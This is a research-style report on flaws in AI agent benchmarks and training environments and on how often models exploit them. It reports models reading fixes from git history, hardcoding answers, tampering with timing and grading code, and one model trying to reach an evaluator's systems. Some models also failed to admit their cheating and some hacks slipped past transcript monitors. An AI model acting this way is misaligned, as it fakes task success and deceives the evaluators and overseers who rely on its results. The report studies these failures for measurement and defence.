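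Models differ greatly in how often they use the history. SWE-Bench Pro's containers held the full history, including the fixes, so Datacurve checked whether models used it when comparing the benchmark with DeepSWE in May 2026. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each passed by reading the answer in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs that Datacurve reviewed, while most models ignored the history.

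Datacurve gave other figures in a talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer:

| Model or family | Reported attempts to recover the fix from git history |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% |
| Gemini models | About 1% on average |
| GPT models | None observed |

AI Engineer describes these figures as attempts, which may explain why they are higher than VentureBeat's. They could also be shares of passing runs only. For example, if a model passes half its runs and cheats successfully in 12% of all runs, it has cheated in 24% of its passing runs. The talk gave no exact denominators, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

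The samples were probably small. If Datacurve reviewed all 90 runs of a model configuration on SWE-Bench Pro, 12% would be about 11 runs, and several of those could come from the same task. Still, the contrast between Claude and the GPT models is so large that small samples are unlikely to explain it.

Evaluators can stop models from copying from later commits. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all commit history after the date of the original issue and blocks network access. A model with a strong tendency to copy therefore couldn't do so in Epoch AI's runs, although it might be able to in someone else's.

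After one flaw is fixed, agents may find another. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the AI company's coding agent found reference solutions in the commit history. After Poolside removed the later commits, its reviewers found several other kinds of reward hack, and they thought some of these could not be prevented by repairing benchmarks alone. They also suggest that models may not have received clear enough instructions about what counts as cheating.

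*Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, by Rajendhran, reports a similar problem with a benchmark that the software company Superconductor made from its own merged pull requests. Agents recovered solutions from the git history, from pull requests and through GitHub's command-line tool. The company found evidence of cheating in 20 of 30 runs by Grok 4.5, although cheating had been uncommon in the agents it tested earlier.

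### Many attempts, few successes

In December 2025, CAISI published a review covering several kinds of shortcut. It built a language-model tool to search the logs of evaluations it had already run, and people then checked every case in which cheating appeared to have succeeded.

| Benchmark | Shortcuts that led to a pass | Attempts that never worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | GPT-5 found solutions online in 3 cases and o3 in 1 | All 14 models guessed at answers |
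| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | o3 read newer code in 2 cases; o4-mini fitted its patch to the tests in 5 | All five models edited test files |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (15 tasks) | At least five models avoided the security weakness they had to exploit | Seven models edited a local copy of the target's code |

On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks once, so the table's 7 successful cases are about 0.3% of 2,490 runs. None of the 7 used the harness flaw that let BenchJack pass every task. The edits to test files failed because the harness undoes them.

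Some of the successful cases may be bad programming rather than attempts to game the grader. In one, the issue described an internal check that failed when certain keys and values overlapped, and suggested removing the duplicates. o4-mini disabled the check instead, and its patch passed. A careless programmer might do the same. The tests should have caught the error either way, so the case is also an ordinary false acceptance.

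On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular software vulnerability to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with data. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so the model passed without showing that it could exploit the vulnerability. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the task design was largely to blame.

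*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025), the paper behind Princeton HAL, also reports that agents looked up answers. The team ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, then used Docent, which searches transcripts with language models, to examine 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, an agent found the expected answer in the published dataset or in a research paper. Those cases are under 0.5% of the transcripts examined, but a larger share of those from AssistantBench. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

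Kapoor and colleagues also found that an agent program supplied with τ-bench leaked some of the benchmark's actual tasks by including them in the worked examples it gives the model. A model that learned from these examples was using its instructions as intended, but the researchers still had to discard the results, which they had already paid to produce.

### Why rates vary

In METR's 2025 evaluation of o3, the rate of reward hacking varied widely by task. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR detected reward hacking in about 1% of all o3's attempts. On one task, however, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs (21%). The task was to speed up an operation on a graphics processor, and o3 altered the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. In a small independent experiment, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*,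 o3 hacked one task from the same benchmark in all ten baseline runs.

Difficulty appears to be one reason for such differences. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. This is much higher than o3's 1%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because o3's is a share of all attempts. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack one programming task in about 80% of runs once the task was hard enough.

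*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for measuring reward hacking, includes nine programming problems whose tests accept only one particular output even though the description allows others. In some of them the required output is arbitrary, so an agent can hardly pass without hardcoding the expected answers or changing the tests. Agents hacked these nine problems much more often than the rest. The sample is small, but the result suggests that tests that reject honest solutions can encourage agents to cheat, so an audit that removes unfair tasks might also reduce hacking.

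The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw an extreme case in a cybersecurity test that it had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

That report, from July 2026, also compares five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. AISI gave each model 475 runs and did not prompt any of them to cheat, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), but all five tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, which would be about 67. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no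 undetected cheating inflated its published capability results.

In AISI's tests, cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI suggests that the details of a model's training, including alignment training, have a large effect. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) also found differences between models given the same opportunities. In eight specially built settings, every frontier model tested exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring, and Grok 4 did so most often.

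METR believes that the evaluator's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also change how often models cheat. CAISI recommends stating the rules clearly and standardising what agents may use, partly to make comparisons between models fair. If one evaluator forbids web searches and another doesn't mention them, the same search breaks the rules in the first test but is arguably normal work in the second.

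An exploitation rate therefore depends on the model, tasks, prompt and level of access, so SWE-bench Verified has no single rate. For example, o3 read newer code in 0.4% of its runs when CAISI allowed internet access, but it could not have done so in the same way on Epoch AI's isolated machines.

### When cheating makes a score uninterpretable

Frequent cheating can make even a well-monitored evaluation unusable, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its collection of software tasks. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Both actions are much harder to explain as ordinary work than reading a git log is.

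METR reports its results as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says that the test used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
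|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting estimates a robust measurement.

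### What a review can miss

CAISI warns that evaluators who read only a few transcripts can easily miss rare cheating. If 1% of runs involve a hack, a reviewer who reads 50 random transcripts has about a 60% chance of seeing none. Language models can search every transcript, but they miss some hacks and flag some runs that don't contain one. CAISI had people check the successes its tool detected, which guards against false positives but doesn't find the cases the tool missed. Kapoor and colleagues likewise checked a sample of the logs that Docent had flagged.

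AISI also estimated how many cases its monitor missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found. This is a better check, but it can't cover kinds of cheating that people also overlook, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if the monitor's remaining false alarms are fewer than the cases it missed.

Honest work can look suspicious in a transcript. A model judge could wrongly flag a permitted search as cheating, especially if it doesn't have the rules the agent was given. The models used by Mohl and colleagues made a similar error when they flagged CORE-Bench's missing packages as a flaw.

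In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning also often didn't mention the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action that AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

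## Why the reported flaw rates differ

Published flaw rates for agent benchmarks range from about 5% to 68%, and some exploits work on every task. Two audits from late 2026 add to the spread. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) used AI agents to re-examine 4,487 runs that five coding benchmarks had accepted. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks that, like SWE-bench's tasks, come from GitHub issues.

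| Audit | Benchmark | Unit | Sample | Error found | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2024 | SWE-bench | Task | 1,699 at random | Mostly false rejection | Any one of three developers | 68.3% |
| Aleithan and colleagues, 2024 | SWE-bench | Accepted patch | 251 from one agent | False acceptance | Three researchers | 31.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Task | All 500, though the method works only on tasks that some agent has solved | False acceptance | New tests and two researchers | 5.2% |
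| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Ten agent benchmarks | Benchmark | Popular and open source | Both | The researchers, with a checklist | 7 of 10 on task validity, 7 of 10 on outcome validity |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Task | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | False rejection | At least six engineers | 59.4% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Accepted patch | 11,041 from the 30 top agents | False acceptance | Tests by a language model | 19.8% |
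| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Ten agent benchmarks | Task | All tasks | Exploits | A working exploit | 33–100% |
| Tu and colleagues, 2026 | ScienceAgentBench | Task | All 102 | Mostly false rejection | Language models, then the benchmark's creators | 11.8% |
| Datacurve, May 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro | Run | 30 random tasks, 30 runs each | Both | A language model | 24% false rejection, 8.5% false acceptance |
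| OpenAI, July 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro | Task | 731, of which a filter sent 286 to review | Mostly false rejection | AI agents with a researcher; separately, five engineers | 27.4%; 34.1% |
| Dan and colleagues, October 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro | Task | All 731 | Both, plus faulty grading set-ups | AI agents and 23 engineers | 65.7% |
| Yao and colleagues, October 2026 | Five coding benchmarks | Accepted run | All 4,487 | False acceptance | Two AI agents | 34.4% |
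| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026 | SWE-Gym | Task | 2,001 | False rejection | Models from two companies | 54.5% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026 | SWE-Gym | Accepted patch | 1,854 | False acceptance | Models from two companies | 26.1% |
| Zhang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026 | DeepSWE | Task | 106 | False acceptance | Shortened reference solutions | 34% |

Most of these figures are compatible because the audits counted different things in different samples. A few conflict, mainly on how often graders accept wrong work.

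### Tasks, patches and runs

The same results can give very different percentages depending on whether patches or tasks are counted. The tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected 19.8% of previously accepted patches, but the rejected patches came from 50.2% of the tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that 26.1% of accepted patches in SWE-Gym were wrong, while 224 of the 432 tasks with an accepted patch (52%) had at least one that was wrong. A task is counted if even one of its accepted patches is wrong, so the share of tasks grows as auditors check more patches.

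UTBoost (Yu et al.) found weak tests in only 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but 15.7% of the accepted patches for those tasks were wrong. The 15.7% excludes patches for all other tasks.

A flaw rate pooled across several benchmarks depends on how many runs come from each one. DeepSWE supplied 63% of the accepted runs that Yao and colleagues examined and 80% of those they judged wrong. Without DeepSWE, the overall share of accepted runs judged wrong would fall from 34.4% to 18.6%. The rates for single benchmarks range from 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% for SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming projects. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from 28 runs on just two tasks.

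### Why 900 runs are not 900 observations

Datacurve's 900 runs on SWE-Bench Pro covered only 30 tasks, and the 30 runs on each task mostly test the same grader on similar patches. If a test requires a function name that the instructions never mention, it will reject nearly every correct fix, so that task's runs will repeatedly show the same fault.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if two runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if they always give the same result. With $n$ runs in total and $m$ runs per task, the data are worth about

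$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. The margin of error for Datacurve's 24% false rejection rate depends heavily on $\rho$ (taking all 900 runs as the denominator):

| Correlation within a task | Independent observations | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | ±3 points |
| 0.2 | 132 | ±7 points |
| 0.5 | 58 | ±11 points |
| 1 | 30 | ±15 points |

A more precise estimate would require more tasks, because running the models more often on the same tasks would hardly help. If runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs on 30 tasks would give only as much information as 60 independent observations.

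### Selecting tasks that models fail

An audit that starts from failures will find many tests that reject correct work. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured this by giving a small language model eight attempts at each task. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The models that judged the tests did not know how often the small model had passed. Labels from human annotators in another study showed a similar gap, 61% against 21%.

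The mix of tasks therefore changes the overall rate. Leaving aside tasks that the researchers could repair, about 45% of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged had such a test. The figure was only 28% in the 512-task sample, partly because they had limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the sample. They had also excluded tasks with some known defects.

Selection also makes OpenAI's two 2026 audits hard to compare. The February figure, 59.4%, is a share of the tasks that o3 had trouble with, while the July figures are shares of the whole public set. The July figures would be 70% and 87% as shares of the 286 tasks that reviewers studied, and the February figure would be the 16.4% minimum discussed earlier as a share of all 500 tasks. SWE-Bench Pro therefore has the higher flaw rate whether both audits are measured against the tasks reviewed or the full set, although it looks lower when "about 30%" is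 compared with 59.4%.

Examining only failed runs also misses wrong solutions that were accepted. In SWE-Gym, wrong patches made up between 19% and 36% of accepted patches at every level of difficulty, so tasks that models usually pass are no less prone to this error. Yao and colleagues examined only accepted runs, so they would miss correct solutions that were rejected.

### The same flaws matter more as models improve

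Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are unsolvable. If a model fails 50% of all tasks, the unsolvable ones make up 10/50, or 20%, of its failures. If a model fails only 15%, they make up 10/15, or 67%. In general, if a share $u$ of the tasks is unsolvable and a model fails a share $f$ of all tasks, unsolvable tasks account for $u/f$ of its failures.

An audit of a strong model's failures can find a flaw rate more than three times as high as an audit of a weak model's failures on the same benchmark. Unsolvable tasks also make strong models look more alike than they are. If 10% of the tasks are unsolvable, a model that fails 15% of all tasks and one that fails 12% make real errors on 5% and 2% of them, so the weaker model makes two and a half times as many real errors.

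The calculation assumes that no model passes an unsolvable task. But models do pass some of the tasks that auditors call broken, so broken tasks make up a smaller share of the failures than $u/f$.

Lenient tests have the reverse effect. If a grader accepts every correct patch and 10% of wrong ones, wrong patches make up 9% of the passes of a model that truly solves half the tasks, but only 1% for a model that solves 90%. This assumes that the tests catch strong and weak models' mistakes equally often, which may be false because a strong model's remaining mistakes could be subtler.

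### How much agreement or proof an audit requires

In OpenAI's 2024 audit, 61.1% of tasks have unfair tests if one annotator's objection is enough and 18.9% if all three must object.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues required evidence when a model suspected that a test was too strict. A coding agent had to write a different fix that followed the issue, and the test had to reject that fix when the agent ran it. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI did this. Models from at least one company upheld a fault in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (54.5%), and models from both did in 963 (48.1%). When the two companies' models disagreed or were unsure, they usually reviewed each other's fixes and debated, which cleared another 171 tasks. Counting those as flawed would raise the rate to 63%.

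Depending on the threshold, the SWE-Gym figure varies from 48% to 63%, a much narrower range than 18.9% to 61.1%. Running the code shows whether a test rejects a particular fix, but deciding whether the fix was a reasonable reading of the issue takes judgment, and here a language model made that judgment.

Requiring proof of a flaw can also make the reported rate too low. The SWE-Gym researchers counted an accepted patch as wrong only if both companies' models labelled it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. This rule misses incomplete fixes that break nothing. They counted 26.1% of accepted patches as wrong and left another 37.3% undetermined, so the true share of wrong patches could be much higher.

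Showing that a grader can accept wrong work is a weaker finding than showing that it often does. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the graders of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with deliberately wrong solutions and found weaknesses in 57 of 146 tasks (39%). In 33 of these, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted a nearly correct result. In the other 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison, which is one part of the grading. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the graders of 6 of 66 tasks (9%) accepted a corrupted output. These percentages don't measure how often real agents submit such work.

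### The kind of flaw

The flaw rates reported for SWE-Bench Pro depend heavily on what the auditors were looking for. OpenAI's reviewers found that the main fault was rejecting valid work in about a quarter of the tasks, and weak tests in fewer than 10%. Yao and colleagues, who searched only for wrong work that had passed, judged 29.2% of accepted runs to be wrong. The 65.7% reported by Dan and colleagues also includes faulty grading set-ups.

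A benchmark's faults also depend on how it is graded. A single model judges the answers to all tasks in MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues submitted identical answers more than once, they got different verdicts on 72 of 500 tasks (14.4%). The judge also rejected a correct answer that was worded differently on 47 tasks. Ordinary software tests can give inconsistent results too, but an audit that only compares the tests with the task instructions would not measure this.

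Correcting only one kind of flaw can make a score less accurate. Yao and colleagues lower the success rate on SWE-Bench Pro from 51.4% to 36.4% by removing undeserved passes, but they do not add back correct runs that the tests rejected. Their method assumes that a benchmark's tests never require more than the instructions do, but OpenAI's audit found many SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose tests do, so 36.4% is probably too low.

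### Judges who disagree about the same work

The largest conflict concerns Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE. Yao and colleagues applied four methods to the same 2,848 accepted runs:

| Method | Accepted runs judged wrong |
|---|---|
| *SWE-ABS*, which writes new tests before seeing any agent's patch | 8.6% |
| *TestJack*, using only tests from an analysis of the task | 12.1% |
| *TestJack*, with a separate audit of every run | 43.5% |
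| *TestJack*'s cheaper version, which audits a few runs per task and applies the resulting tests to all of them | 64.0% |

In the full version, an AI agent splits the instructions into requirements and writes tests for any that a patch may violate. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes and the patch fails. A second agent then checks that the instructions asked for the behaviour being tested. Failing one valid test is enough to reject the run, so longer instructions give a patch more chances to fail.

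The full audit rejected only about half of the runs that the cheaper version rejected. About 32% of the runs failed both audits, and about 76% failed at least one. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague instructions. In one DeepSWE task, for example, a program writes its output to a file that the user names. The reference solution handles file names containing a colon, but many agents' patches do not, and the instructions don't make clear that they must.

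Other cases are unambiguous. In another task, the tests checked whether some compressed data was smaller than a baseline. When the data was too large, Gemini 3.1 Pro's patch cut off the end, which corrupted the data but still passed the tests.

Datacurve reported a false acceptance rate of 0.3% for DeepSWE. As VentureBeat describes it, that is a share of *wrong* solutions, while the later study's 43.5% is a share of *accepted* ones. The results still conflict when both are expressed as shares of wrong solutions. DeepSWE's tests rejected 3,388 runs in the later study. If all of those were wrong, the tests accepted 1,240 of 4,628 wrong runs, or 27%. The difference must come mostly from the judges' standards or from the sample of 30 tasks. Datacurve's model judged whether a patch solved the problem overall, which is a more forgiving standard than whether it met every requirement.

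Human checks suggest that some of the models' verdicts are too harsh. Two of the SWE-Gym researchers reviewed, without knowing the verdicts, 15 accepted patches that the models had called wrong. One agreed with the models on 10 patches and the other on 12. If those rates held for all the patches, the 26.1% figure would fall to between 17% and 21%, though 15 patches are too few for a firm correction. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, OpenAI's engineers were harsher than its AI agents.

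### Figures that changed in quotation

Some of the confusion comes from papers that misreport earlier audits. In the introduction to the BenchJack paper, Wang and colleagues write that OpenAI found flawed tests that "could pass with incorrect solutions" in over half of a sample from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported the opposite fault, that the tests "reject functionally correct submissions". Anyone who corrected scores based on the BenchJack paper's account would lower them, when OpenAI's finding implies that they were already too low. The paper also calls the tasks a "sampled subset" without mentioning that OpenAI chose ones a model had trouble with.

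Inconsistent vocabulary makes this mistake easy. In its February audit, OpenAI called a test "narrow" if it accepted too few solutions. Yu and colleagues had used "too narrow" for tests that check too little and so accept too many solutions. By July, OpenAI had replaced "narrow" with "overly strict".

The BenchJack introduction also says that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet engaged in reward hacking in more than 30% of METR's evaluation runs. According to OpenAI's system card, METR detected reward hacking in about 1% of all of o3's attempts. A rate above 30% can hold for o3 only on a small subset of those attempts, and the introduction does not mention this restriction.

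The checklist paper by Zhu and colleagues misreports some of UTBoost's results. UTBoost changed 40.9% of the ranks on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard and 24.4% on Verified. The case study in the checklist paper's appendix swaps these two figures and gives the share of Verified tasks with weak tests as 5.3% instead of 5.2%. The paper's introduction has the right figure for Verified, 24%, but describes it as a share of the top 50 positions. These errors occurred even though Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang co-wrote both papers. Later versions of either paper may correct them.

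### What the evidence supports

For a few coding benchmarks, several audits agree well enough to give a range:

| Flaw | Benchmark | Supported range |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects some correct work | SWE-bench Verified | 16–23% of tasks |
| Rejects some correct work | SWE-Bench Pro, original version | 21–35% of tasks |
| Rejects some correct work | SWE-Gym | 48–55% of tasks |
| Accepts wrong work | SWE-bench Verified | 8–15% of accepted patches |
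| Accepts wrong work | SWE-Gym | 17–26% of accepted patches, or more if many undetermined patches are wrong |

The first range runs from the minimum implied by OpenAI's February audit to the share of tasks flagged by Aggarwal and Hu's two judging models. The SWE-Bench Pro range runs from the share of tasks whose tests Dan and colleagues found to contradict or go beyond the instructions to Aggarwal and Hu's 35%. The range for wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified covers four methods: PatchDiff, PROBE, TestJack and SWE-ABS (after removing the tasks whose new tests were originally too strict). The two SWE-Gym ranges come from a single study and are less certain.

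The published figures for false acceptances on DeepSWE are too far apart to support a range. On SWE-Bench Pro, only *TestJack* has tested a large set of accepted patches by running code, so no other figure is closely comparable to its 29.2%.

Outside software engineering, the best figures are that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors and at least 12% of ScienceAgentBench tasks have confirmed defects. Neither figure is a good guide to other benchmarks in the same fields. There is also no general rate for how often agents use exploits, because it varies so much between models and set-ups.

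No audit supports an estimate of the flaw rate across all agent benchmarks. Auditors have mostly chosen popular, open-source benchmarks, and nobody has drawn a random sample from the full set. Even the broadest survey, Auto Benchmark Audit, counted flags raised by a language model, and nobody checked most of them.

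## How far the findings carry over to private training environments

Anyone can inspect a public benchmark, but AI companies keep most of their training environments private. There is good evidence that private environments have the same kinds of flaws as public benchmarks, but much less evidence on whether those flaws are as common.

### What outsiders can observe

AI companies do not publish audits of their full sets of environments. Some have described problems they found in their own training, but they choose what to disclose. People who build environments have also discussed such problems in interviews. Researchers have audited public training sets, whose tasks come from GitHub in much the same way as some private ones. Anyone can check these public sets, but their builders may have spent less on quality than builders of private ones.

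SWE-Bench Pro could offer a closer comparison because its makers kept 1,134 of its 1,865 tasks private. An audit of both sets would show whether the private tasks are as flawed as the public ones. However, the audits by OpenAI and by Dan and colleagues covered only the 731 public tasks.

### The same kinds of flaws

The most direct evidence is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April 2026 the company froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it had been building them faster than it could vet them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Auditors have found all three problems in public benchmarks.

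Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It traced the accident to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments. The problem resembles the harness-level flaws that Wang and colleagues found in public benchmarks, because one fault in shared software can affect many tasks, although it was not a grading error.

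The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, describes similar faults in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), in coding tasks it builds automatically from GitHub pull requests. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions that an agent could not read. Some tests checked something unrelated to the task, and others required the solution to repeat a typo from the original code.

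The team also reviewed how one of its models behaved on the training tasks. The model passed 60.0% of all runs. The table shows how often it tried various shortcuts and how often those runs passed.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the patch to suit the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
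| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up fixes outside the environment | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and blocked internet access for tasks that did not need it. It thinks the low pass rates for most of these behaviours suggest that these measures helped. The rates may also be low because the model tried shortcuts mainly on tasks it found hard, many of which it would have failed anyway. If so, the high pass rate for retrieved solutions is more notable, because the model would probably have failed many of those tasks without them.

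Barber and Denain's interviewees also mentioned models that look up solutions or read future commits. Some flaws may come directly from public benchmarks. Prime Intellect, which pays outside developers to build environments, has asked for some based on prominent benchmarks.

### How common the flaws are

Anthropic's figure of more than 10% is hard to compare with the rates for public benchmarks because it is a share of environments, not tasks. Barber and Denain explain that a coding environment often has a single task, while a simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds. Anthropic does not report how many tasks were affected or how many environments had each kind of fault.

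The figure is also for environments already in use. Anthropic had been reviewing all its environments automatically before and during training, so these had passed earlier checks. The company acknowledges that some flawed environments still go undetected. The true share of flawed environments at the time was therefore probably higher than the share it flagged, and the share among newly built environments may have been higher still.

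Public training sets have much higher rates of invalid tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that about half the tasks in SWE-Gym had tests that reject correct fixes. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited three other public sets, starting with 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. They discarded 15% because the tasks would not run or the tests did not distinguish the original code from the gold patch. The remaining 17,861 had passed the usual automatic check.

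An AI agent then examined each task. It could read the gold patch and the tests, and it wrote deliberately wrong patches to see whether the training grader would accept them.

| Result | Tasks | Share of 17,861 |
|---|---|---|
| The tests accept a plausible wrong patch | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| The tests are too strict or check the wrong thing | 4,028 | 22.6% |
| The issue omits something the tests require | 1,233 | 6.9% |
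| The gold patch does not fix the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| Other | 56 | 0.3% |
| No fault found | 6,267 | 35.1% |

The agent checked the gold patch first, then the tests, and looked for omissions in the issue only if both were sound. A task with weak tests and a vague issue therefore counts only under weak tests, so the 6.9% figure underestimates how many tasks are underspecified. The 30.0% figure does not measure how often a model in training would write a wrong patch that passes.

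Unlike the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the tasks in these sets were not all screened by people. If a company collects coding tasks automatically and checks only that the gold patch passes, a large share of them are likely to be flawed. Companies that review their tasks more carefully could have much lower rates. There is even less evidence about tasks outside programming, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, which Barber and Denain describe as a major area of growth.

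### Reasons to expect more flaws in private sets

One reason is that companies build environments so quickly. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026, reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than it could filter or repair them. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling up is the "number one bottleneck". A researcher worried that contractors might be using language models to do their work. Another complained that builders use AI to make buggy copies of websites that are useless as environments.

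The audits of public training sets support this concern, at least for automatically generated tasks. But SWE-bench was also built automatically from GitHub, and OpenAI removed more than two-thirds of the tasks its annotators reviewed. Private coding tasks may therefore be no worse than the original SWE-bench, but still considerably worse than benchmarks that people have screened.

Private environments also get less outside scrutiny. Independent researchers found many of the faults in public benchmarks, but usually only the builder and its customers can examine a private environment, and these insiders can be too lenient. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Builders sell some environments to several companies, so one overlooked flaw could affect several models.

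Training makes exploitable tasks easier to detect than many benchmarks do, because a model attempts each task repeatedly and the company has a record of every attempt. If the model finds a shortcut, the evidence is in those records, but someone still has to look for it. Anthropic did not notice Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in that model's training.

### Reasons to expect fewer

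Companies have a financial reason to buy good tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Mechanize, which builds training environments, estimates that a company then spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. A company that buys a cheap but broken task can therefore waste more on computing than it saved on the price.

Paying experts does not guarantee sound tasks, though. Professional engineers had reviewed every task in SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI still judged about 30% of the public ones broken. A better safeguard is to have someone solve the task without seeing the reference solution. One founder recommended this for tasks that models never solve, and Dan and colleagues did it for the instructions they corrected.

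Such checks need not be very expensive. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours checking 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each. If a company had 10,000 similar tasks and flagged the same share (27%), checking the flagged tasks would take about 5,500 hours, less than three years of full-time work for one person. A large AI company could afford that, but it is unclear how many companies do such checks. The checks also cover only the tasks that an automated audit flags.

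Automated audits also make mistakes. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a language model trained to predict whether tasks are sound from OpenAI's 2024 annotations, which were inconsistent because the annotators often disagreed. The Qwen Team uses an AI agent that explores each task's environment before judging the task. When this agent had access to the gold patch, it judged whether the tests matched the instruction with 76% precision and 87% recall, so nearly a quarter of its positive verdicts disagreed with human labels.

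Automated screening seems to identify real problems. Models had substantially higher solve rates on tasks that *SWE-rebench V2* labels as clean than on tasks with a warning label. The Qwen Team found that screening its training tasks improved a model's results on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

Companies can also repair environments after training has begun. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

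How well repairs work depends partly on the fault. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,909 (92%) of the 5,351 tasks that accepted wrong patches. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to repair overly strict tasks by adding the missing requirements to the instructions, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed their checks. The checks required that the new text not reveal the solution and that the repaired task pass the whole audit again.

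A cheaper measure is to filter tasks by pass rate, where a company has a model attempt each task several times and drops those it never solves. Multiple interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This removes many broken tasks, because an unsolvable task normally has a pass rate of zero, but it is poor at finding the flaws that do the most harm in training.

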